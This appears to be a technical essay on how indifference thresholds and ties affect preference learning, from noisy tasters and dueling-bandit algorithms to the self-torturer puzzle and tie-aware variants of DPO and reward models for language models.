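A noiseless evaluator gives the same answer however often we repeat the question. With noise, repetition is useful because the evaluator prefers the better option slightly more often than the worse one. With γ = σ = 0.04 and a difference of 0.01, the evaluator prefers the better option 30% of the time and the worse one 19% of the time, and answers "same" 51% of the time.

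The difference of 0.01 is 0.177 standard deviations of the perceived difference. Using the information per answer calculated as before, the number of answers needed for the estimated difference to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is:

n = (1.96 / 0.177)² / information per answer

The numerator is about 123. For each type of answer, the table gives the result and the larger number needed for an 80% chance of passing 1.96 standard errors. With only the smaller number, the chance is about even.

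| Type of answer | Information per answer | Answers for 1.96 standard errors | Answers for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 0.80 | 153 | 313 |
| Forced, following the faint perception | 0.63 | 195 | 399 |
| Forced, coin flip | 0.38 | 320 | 653 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples these numbers.

An extruder session allows 29 comparisons, so even the smallest number of comparisons in the table would take more than five sessions. The calculation also assumes independent errors and no order bias. If an evaluator favours whichever option comes second, repeating a pair in the same order could make a wrong answer look more certain.

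When evaluators are noisy, comparing x and y through a third option is usually less efficient than repeating the direct comparison, because the answers are split between two comparisons and the errors of both affect the result. With γ = σ, the indirect method takes about four times as many answers. It becomes more efficient only when γ exceeds about 3.2σ, where equal options tie about 98% of the time. For example, with γ = 0.04 and σ = 0.005, the evaluator would name the better of two options 0.01 apart about once in 90,000 direct comparisons. Comparing both with a third option one threshold below them would settle the order in about a dozen answers.

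### Finding the Copeland winner

These calculations assume that a utility function exists and that the form of the noise is known. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) assumes neither. In its setting, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options from a fixed set and receives the answer "better", "same" or "worse". Each pair has its own unknown probabilities for the three answers. The algorithm must find the best option using as few answers as possible, while keeping its probability of error within a chosen limit.

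Without a utility function, "best" needs a definition, and Bengs and colleagues use the Copeland score. Each option is scored against every other option, getting one point if "better" is the most likely answer and half a point if "same" is. The options with the highest score are the Copeland winners, and at least one always exists.

Take A, B and C again, with utilities of 0, 0.03 and 0.06 and γ = σ = 0.04. "Same" is the most likely answer for A and B and for B and C, while C usually beats A. The scores are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 1.5 for C, so C wins even though it usually ties with B. C scores higher than B because it beats A and B only ties with A, just as a third option separates two close ones in a semiorder.

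If evaluators follow the threshold model, the option with the highest utility is always a Copeland winner, because it does at least as well as any other option against every rival. It may tie for first place with options that get the same result as it does against every third option. At γ = σ = 0.04, "same" is the most likely answer for utility differences up to 0.033, so choosing a winner with lower utility loses at most 0.033.

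Bengs and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of answers. In the worst case, any algorithm needs a number proportional to:

(n² / m²) × log(1 / permitted error)

Here n is the number of options and m is the smallest gap, across all pairs, between the probabilities of the two most likely answers. The n² arises because a large share of all pairs must be settled.

Their algorithm, POCOWISTA, comes close to this bound, needing at most about log n times as many answers. It keeps two scores for each option: a current score, and a potential score equal to the current score plus one point for every option it has not yet been compared with. It compares the option with the highest potential score to the highest-scoring option it has not yet been compared with, repeating the question until one of the three answers is reliably the most common. It then updates both scores, and stops when one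 option's current score is at least as high as every other option's potential score.

Pairs are hardest for POCOWISTA when two answers are almost equally common. For B and C, the evaluator answers "same" 46% of the time and prefers C 43% of the time. With a permitted overall error of 5%, POCOWISTA's stopping rule would need roughly 16,000 answers to settle this pair, compared with about 130 for A and C. Under the threshold model, about 18 answers would put C ahead of B by 1.96 standard errors. The two standards of certainty differ, but most of the gap arises because POCOWISTA only identifies the most common answer and cannot use the fact that the evaluator prefers C far more often than B.

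A second version, TRA-POCOWISTA, reduces the worst-case growth from n² log n to n log n by inferring some results instead of querying the evaluator. For instance, if B ties with C and C beats A, it records a win for B over A. This requires indifference to be transitive, which a semiorder does not guarantee. In the example, if the algorithm compares C with A and then B with C, it gives B and C 1.5 points each and may return B, which has a regret of 0.03.

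The experiments contained no ties, because Bengs and colleagues knew of no other algorithm for this problem that allows them. With 20 options, a permitted error of 5% and every win probability at least 0.1 away from one half, POCOWISTA needed 3,621 answers on average over 100 runs. Two earlier algorithms needed 26,641 and 34,449. When win probabilities could be as close as 0.05 to one half, POCOWISTA needed 69,218. None of the algorithms picked a wrong winner, which suggests that all of them ask more questions than necessary. A website with many visitors could collect this many answers, but an extruder operator could not provide them.

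### Regret compared with the band

With only 30 options, Erarslan and colleagues' simulated evaluators often led the algorithm to within one threshold of the best option. Dividing the average regrets in their benchmarks by γ gives the remaining loss in thresholds:

| Function | γ = 0.04, band ignored | γ = 0.04, band learned | γ = 0.1, band ignored | γ = 0.1, band learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
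| Six-hump | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Bohachevsky | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Levy13 | 0.73 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| Bukin6 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Cross-Tray | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Ackley | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

On the first four functions, average regret was below the threshold even when the algorithm ignored the band. On Bohachevsky with γ = 0.1, learning the band reduced average regret to a hundredth of the threshold. Regret can fall this low because the Gaussian process models utility as changing smoothly, so noticeable differences between distant settings help locate the peak between them. Photographers can focus a lens in a similar way, by turning the ring until the picture blurs on one side, then on the other, and settling in between. On the last three functions, which are more jagged, 30 comparisons were too few to get within one threshold of the best option.

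An improvement smaller than γ may not be worth having. On Branin at γ = 0.04, every method's average regret was below the threshold, including POP-BO's 0.030 and EUBO's 0.034. Suppose the evaluator compares two options with regrets of 0.031 and 0.020, the averages without a band and with a learned one. They would prefer the better option 30% of the time and the worse one 18% of the time, and otherwise answer "same". If the options were equal, they would prefer each one 24% of the time, so they would hardly notice the improvement. On Ackley, the corresponding difference is 0.070, and they would prefer the better option 70% of the time. Even on Branin, some runs without a band probably ended with regret above the threshold, because the standard deviation across runs was 0.019.

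A difference one evaluator misses may still matter to others. Erarslan and colleagues describe the operator's choice as a preliminary step before instruments analyse the texture and a trained panel assesses the product. The choices of many people can also reveal a difference that no single person reliably notices. If 10,000 customers with γ = σ = 0.04 each compared two products 0.01 apart, about 1,100 more would prefer the better product than would prefer the worse one.

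People with finer perception may also have more at stake. A loss of 0.03 is three quarters of a threshold for someone with γ = 0.04 but one and a half thresholds for someone with γ = 0.02. Argenziano and Gilboa defend the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to treat one just-noticeable difference as equally important for everyone. On this view, the loss of 0.03 counts twice as much for the more sensitive person. In their example, two colleagues both want a parking space by their building. One can walk and may not notice having to climb two steps, but the other uses a wheelchair and would. Whether thresholds should determine how much people's interests count is an ethical question, and their argument does not depend on any particular method of learning utilities.

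### When unnoticeable losses add up

Small losses also matter when someone accepts many in a row. Suppose a food company repeatedly replaces an ingredient with a cheaper one, lowering the product's utility by 0.01 each time. A noiseless taster with γ = 0.04 who compares each version with the previous one always answers "same". After ten changes, the product's utility has fallen by 0.1, or 2.5 times the threshold.

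Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer (1990) is an extreme version. *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* (Voorhoeve and Binmore, 2005) retells it with Alice, who wears a device that gives her a continuous electric current. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and she cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week she may turn it up by one and receive $10,000, but she can never turn it back down. Each increase seems worth taking, yet at 1,000 she would be in so much pain that she would gladly return all the money to go back to 0.

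Quinn thought that Alice's preferences were reasonable even though they form a cycle. He proposed that she choose an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, considers this kind of response and others, and asks when it is rational to abandon an earlier intention.

Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that at least one increase must change how Alice feels. Suppose she repeatedly records how she feels at each setting, a test also used by Frank Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) in *Self torture and group beneficence*. Her reports at 0 are all "no discomfort", and those at 1,000 describe terrible pain. The proportions of different reports must therefore change between at least one pair of neighbouring settings, even if she cannot tell those two apart when she compares them directly. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare Alice to a meter that shows only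 whole kilovolts. Most small increases in voltage don't change its reading, but as the voltage rises, one eventually does.

They conclude that no fixed just-noticeable difference can apply to Alice across the whole dial. This is compatible with Luce's rule for direct comparisons. If her discomfort grows steadily and she compares each setting with 0, one increase will take the difference past her threshold. She can then tell the higher of two neighbouring settings from 0 but not the lower, so setting 0 serves as the third option that separates them.

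The costs in the puzzle can also be tiny but noticeable. Alice might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that her mistake is to treat these frequencies as the same and decide on the money alone. Psychologists have found that people often simplify choices in this way, which can lead them to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. Voorhoeve and Binmore think a rational person who noticed this cycle would revise those preferences.

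Suppose the harm from the pain can be divided among the increases. Alice would gladly give up $10 million to undo 1,000 increases, so each one does her more than $10,000 worth of harm on average. At least one must therefore do more harm than its payment makes up for.

Critics have questioned whether reports of experience are reliable enough to support arguments like Voorhoeve and Binmore's. Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids relying on them. In his version, 1,000 people can each raise a victim's discomfort by one level. Suppose that no single increase makes the victim worse off, and that a lottery picks a level from 0 to 999 at random. If every possible result is raised by one, the victim is no worse off whichever level the lottery picks, so the new lottery should be no worse than the old one. But the new lottery picks from 1 to 1,000, so it differs from the old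 one only in replacing a one-in-a-thousand chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is clearly worse. Someone who insists that no increase makes the victim worse off must give up the principle that an act is permissible if it is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, offer a different solution based on projects with no definite point of completion. Living without serious pain seems to be such a project, since no particular setting marks its end. They argue that ordinary reasoning about means and ends, applied to such projects, explains what Alice should do. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their case for revising standard theories of rational choice fails if the puzzle is only a version of the paradox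 of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. He argues that they have not shown that the puzzle is more than this.

The food company can avoid the problem without settling this dispute by having the taster compare each new version with the original recipe. The noiseless taster would notice the decline at the fifth change, when the total loss reaches 0.05. A taster with σ = 0.04 would prefer the original to the tenth version 86% of the time. The extruder algorithm also avoids the problem, even when it compares consecutive batches, because a tie does not make it accept the newer batch.

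## Does ignoring ties matter for reward models of language models?

Developers of language models collect far more comparisons than an extruder operator could. An evaluator reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that assigns a number to any reply to any prompt. This number, the reward, is a learned utility, and developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model. They then train the language model to produce replies with high rewards.

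Most developers either leave out near-equal pairs or record a winner for them. Experiments so far suggest that recording an arbitrary winner does some harm, while leaving the pairs out does little. The evidence is weak because most of the ties in these experiments came from automatic scores or other language models rather than people.

### Why the size of a reward difference matters

A language model trained only for reward can end up producing strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and a reference model, usually the same model before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues give the formula for the best trade-off. For two replies to the same prompt, it implies:

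π(y₁) / π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

Here π is the probability that the trained model produces a reply, π_ref is the same for the reference model, and r is the reward.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to produce either of two replies, and the first has a reward 1 higher. With β = 0.5, the trained model produces the first reply 7.4 times as often as the second. If the learned difference is only half as large, the ratio falls to 2.7, the same as the correct difference would give with β = 1. Halving every reward difference therefore has the same effect as doubling the penalty coefficient β, even though the replies are still ranked correctly.

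Developers could undo a uniform shrinkage by lowering β, and those who tune β by trial and error might do so without noticing. But coin flips shrink small differences more than large ones. Under the Rao-Kupper model with θ = 3, lowering β by a quarter would correct the small differences, but a true difference of 4 would then act like one of 4.68. The shrinkage doesn't matter if the reward model is used only to pick the best of several finished replies, because that choice depends only on how the model ranks them.

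Disagreement between evaluators also shrinks reward differences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found that a Bradley-Terry model learned smaller differences from soft labels, which record how divided the evaluators were, than from a single winner per pair. A small difference can therefore mean either that everyone finds two replies nearly equal or that people disagree strongly about them.

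Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express the reward difference through the language model's own probabilities:

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β log( π(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ) − β log( π(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) )

Training puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the evaluators' answers become likely.

### What developers do with near-equal pairs

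Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, who keep pairs with a clearly better reply and "discard samples with similar responses". The developers of Qwen2 instead generate several replies and keep only the ones that a reward model scores highest and lowest.

Researchers often leave out ties that people have reported. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that 26% of the answers in MultiPref, a dataset of human judgements, are ties, and excludes them from both training and testing. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) also excludes people's ties. The benchmark RewardBench 2 has a category called "Ties" for prompts with several correct answers, but *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) omits this category because its method assumes a single best reply.

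Other datasets keep tied pairs and record a winner. GPT-4 scored the replies in UltraFeedback, and Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, found identical scores in 17% of pairs. In a popular version of the dataset that names a winner in every pair, 12% of pairs are still tied. One such pair has two replies about the dancer Ninette de Valois that both score 8.5 and differ mainly in wording, yet the dataset marks one as better.

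*AIR* (2025) recommends pairs whose quality scores differ by 2 or 3 points, rather than very close pairs or those with the widest gaps, to balance clear preferences against coverage.

### DPO with a tie option

If a dataset labels an arbitrary reply in a tied pair as the winner, ordinary DPO always raises that reply's reward relative to the other's, however large the difference already is. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula with either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula, so that a tie moves the reward difference towards zero. When the difference is 1, ordinary DPO increases it with a weight of 0.27, while the Rao-Kupper version reduces it with a weight of 0.37 (at θ = 3) and the Davidson version with a weight of 0.12 (at ν = 1).

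Researchers tested whether ignoring ties matters in translation and summarization. For Chinese to English, a 7-billion-parameter language model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic measure BLEURT scored them against a human translation. The highest and lowest scorers formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. This gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. For summaries, the researchers trained a smaller model with DPO and, for each prompt, treated the pair with the smallest reward difference as a tie.

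The translation columns of the table give the best BLEURT score for each method and the lowest KL divergence at which the method reached it. They leave out one DPO run whose translations were three times as long as the human ones. The summary columns show the run with a KL divergence closest to 10 and how often an automatic judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones.

| Training | BLEURT | KL | Summaries preferred | KL |
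|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 0 | 37.5% | 0 |
| DPO, clear pairs only | 67.1 | 29.0 | 63.7% | 10.0 |
| DPO, ties added | 66.6 | 18.2 | 57.8% | 7.6 |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 67.1 | 11.7 | 68.0% | 12.5 |
| Davidson, ties added | 67.1 | 13.3 | 67.2% | 9.9 |

Adding ties hurt ordinary DPO but not the other two versions, which matched the translation quality of DPO trained only on clear pairs and stayed closer to the reference model. A developer who doesn't mind the extra divergence would therefore lose no translation quality here by discarding ties.

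The smaller divergence may partly reflect the choice of β. The highest β tried for DPO on clear pairs was 1.55, and the translation score had not started to fall by then, so a higher β might have given the same quality closer to the reference model. The summary results come from one training run per setting and 256 summaries, so each percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. On a third task, French-to-English translation, the versions with ties had no clear advantage. The Rao-Kupper version's best BLEURT score was 76.6, against 76.5 for DPO on clear pairs, but its translations were 20% longer than the human ones and scored lower on another measure of quality.

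Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models could recognize ties among new translations. These are the results for β = 0.1:

| Training | Clear pairs correct | Ties recognized |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper, ties added | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The Rao-Kupper version identified more than twice as many ties as DPO trained on clear pairs, but got fewer clear pairs right. Part of this is due to the scale of the rewards. With θ = 3, the test counts a pair as a tie if the reward difference is below 0.85. DPO trained on clear pairs generally produces much larger differences, with a standard deviation of 13.2 even on tied pairs, compared with 1.3 for the Rao-Kupper version. A separate cutoff for each model would make the test fairer.

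A simpler remedy is to keep the Bradley-Terry formula and count each tie as half a win for each reply. This also moves the difference towards zero, with a weight of 0.23 when the difference is 1. Chen and colleagues did not try this. The closest test is in *RENEW* (2026), which trains models to predict how a simulated environment changes, using preferences from a program with access to the true outcome. Counting ties as half-wins and dropping them gave similar results there, and neither was consistently better across three environments.

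### Correcting for ties that nobody recorded

Liu and colleagues added their correction for coin flips to DPO as an offset and tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people had to choose between two replies. The results improved, although the offset appears to have the wrong sign, as explained earlier. For a model with 160 million parameters, accuracy on new pairs rose from 53.3% without the offset to 55.8% with θ = 2 and 60.4% with θ = 5, but was slightly lower, at 59.6%, with θ = 10.

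With unlimited comparisons, even an offset with the right sign should not raise accuracy, because it changes the size of each reward difference but not which reply is ahead. In a short training run, however, it can change how much each pair counts. With θ = 5, the offset multiplies small differences by 1.8 before they enter the loss, which gives less weight to pairs the model already orders correctly and more to those it gets wrong. Ordinary DPO with β = 0.18 would do almost the same, but Liu and colleagues kept β at 0.1, so they cannot tell whether accounting for hidden ties helped.

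The improvement could also be chance. All four accuracies are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a test set of about 240 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points for each accuracy. The 7-point gain would then be only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. Also, θ = 5 was the best of three values tried on the same pairs.

Two other language models, Llama and Qwen, also judged a model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with the offset at θ = 5, against ordinary DPO. Excluding ties, the model with the offset won 55.8% of Llama's comparisons and 53.7% of Qwen's. If a third of Llama's verdicts had been ties, for example, the model with the offset would have won 37% of all Llama's comparisons and lost 29%.

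Liu and colleagues asked Llama and Qwen to find ties in HH-RLHF. Of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen labelled 3,553 (about 2%). They then trained models with ordinary DPO and with the Rao-Kupper version on sets with different shares of ties. The Rao-Kupper version did better as the share rose, and won significantly more than half of the comparisons when every training pair was a tie.

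DPO's starting point explains that last result. Training normally begins from the reference model, so every reward difference starts at zero, where the Rao-Kupper loss for a tie is lowest. Training on ties alone therefore leaves the model unchanged. The comparison shows that an untrained model beats one trained to prefer arbitrary winners, which is a good reason not to record such winners but little evidence about what a model can learn from ties.

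### Ties reported by people

Both groups name the lack of human-labelled ties as a limitation. Guo and colleagues used a dataset that has them, a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena in which 29% of the answers are ties. Their method, TODO, is another version of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper model, with a threshold α = log θ that the user sets. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on votes without ties and on a set with 17% ties, then measured accuracy on new pairs:

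| Method | Trained without ties | Trained with 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| TODO, α = 0.1 | 76.8% | 78.5% |
| TODO, α = 0.5 | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| TODO, α = 0.8 | 77.3% | 76.4% |

The pattern resembles Chen and colleagues' results, since ties lowered the accuracy of ordinary DPO and, when the threshold was narrow, raised that of TODO. But the best result with ties is only one point above ordinary DPO without them. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 pairs, which would make one point about one standard error.

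Ordinary DPO seemed to give better replies when its training data included people's ties from Chatbot Arena. On MT Bench, where a GPT-4 model grades answers to open-ended questions, adding these ties raised its score from 5.50 to 5.71 and TODO's from 5.52 to 5.83. When the ties came from identical scores in UltraFeedback, ordinary DPO fell from 5.94 to 5.55 and TODO rose from 5.85 to 5.96. People produced the ties in Chatbot Arena but not in UltraFeedback, though the datasets also differ in their prompts and replies.

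The choice of threshold can determine whether training works at all. Training failed with α = 0.8 on UltraFeedback pairs without ties, although the paper describes performance as fairly insensitive to α between 0.1 and 0.8. With α = 1.2, it failed on both sets of Chatbot Arena votes. Chen and colleagues used almost the same value, log 3 (about 1.10), on other models and data without this problem. The best accuracy in the table came from α = 0.1, which implies that equally good replies tie only 5% of the time, far below the share of ties in the training data. A threshold that helps training may therefore not be a good estimate of the evaluators' indifference band.

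### Learning the thresholds from graded answers

In some datasets, people rate how much better one reply is than another. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from significantly worse to significantly better, with "about equal" in the middle. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models that learn the thresholds between these levels together with the rewards. The interval for "about equal" is the indifference band. Agresti had fitted the same kind of model to the seven-point comparisons of typewriter ribbons.

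As with γ earlier, a perfect fit would let the rewards and thresholds grow without limit, so Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty on large thresholds. Their main alternatives were three adjustments to the Bradley-Terry loss in which developers set by hand how much a stronger preference counts.

They trained three language models on each dataset and tested them on two benchmarks. The version with symmetric thresholds, in which swapping the two replies only reverses the answer, beat all three adjustments in 7 of the 12 comparisons. This is encouraging, since four equally good methods would each come first in about 3. The results vary widely, from 4 points above the best adjustment to 4 points below it.

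They also report that when the ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored the wrong reply higher, it did so by an average of 3.8 units of reward, compared with 0.5 for the model with thresholds. But reward has no natural unit, and the penalty on thresholds favours a smaller scale. Dividing each model's errors by its typical reward difference would show how much of the reduction isn't due to scale. The number of errors doesn't depend on scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

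A reward model trained together with its thresholds predicted the exact level for 30% of 448 new pairs, while ordinary reward models with thresholds added after training did so for at most 16%. This gap may exaggerate the advantage of joint training. Always predicting the most common of the seven levels would be right at least 14% of the time, yet two of the three models with added thresholds scored lower than that. Their thresholds probably generalized poorly to new pairs, which a better method of fitting them might fix.

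Learned thresholds can also compensate for differences in how people use the scale. Moving labels up or down by one level left the average score on one benchmark between 0.81 and 0.85, even when every label was moved. The score with the original labels was 0.84.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to estimate a probability for each possible rating of a reply. One reply beats another if its rating is higher. If two replies each have an equal chance of every rating from 1 to 5, each wins 40% of the time and they get the same rating 20% of the time. That 20% could be used as the probability of a tie, but the model is trained only on pairs with a winner, which makes equal ratings less likely. The largest versions of the model scored higher on average across four benchmarks than the reward models they were compared with. Those models were built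 on other language models, so the scores do not isolate the effect of using ratings.

### What does a draw between chatbots mean?

All these methods assume that a tie means two replies are close in quality. Votes from Chatbot Arena can be used to check this assumption. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors see two replies without knowing which models wrote them, and can vote for either reply, for "tie" or for "both are bad". Neither of the last two options indicates a preference, but "both are bad" also indicates that the replies are poor, which a model based only on utility differences cannot take into account.

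Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes, 160,000 in total, of which 30% to 40% were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally good and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues predicted each vote, including draws, from the earlier ones, and their predictions improved when they ignored draws in updating the ratings. The average relative gain was 3.0% for Elo, the chess rating system, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry and 0.5% for TrueSkill, a system developed for video games. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help.

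TrueSkill is essentially Thurstone's model with an indifference band, so it makes sense that it gained least from ignoring draws. But the differences between the systems are small, and the systems also vary in other ways.

To see what makes draws likely, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 3,000 prompts for difficulty and objectivity. Draws were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts and 35% more likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings had almost no effect. The researchers conclude that a draw depends more on the question than on whether the chatbots are equally able.

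A weak effect of ratings on draws is consistent with an indifference band for replies. Two chatbots of very different ability may both answer an easy question correctly, so their replies are nearly equal. The draw is still useful for training a reward model, because a reward model scores replies. A threshold model of overall ability would also predict only a weak effect of ratings. If θ = 2, equally good chatbots draw 33% of the time, and chatbots 100 Elo points apart draw 31% of the time.

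A leaderboard, by contrast, gives each chatbot a single score for all questions, so it cannot account for ties being more likely on some prompts than on others. This may be one reason *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found errors above 10% when applying the standard Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to Arena ties.
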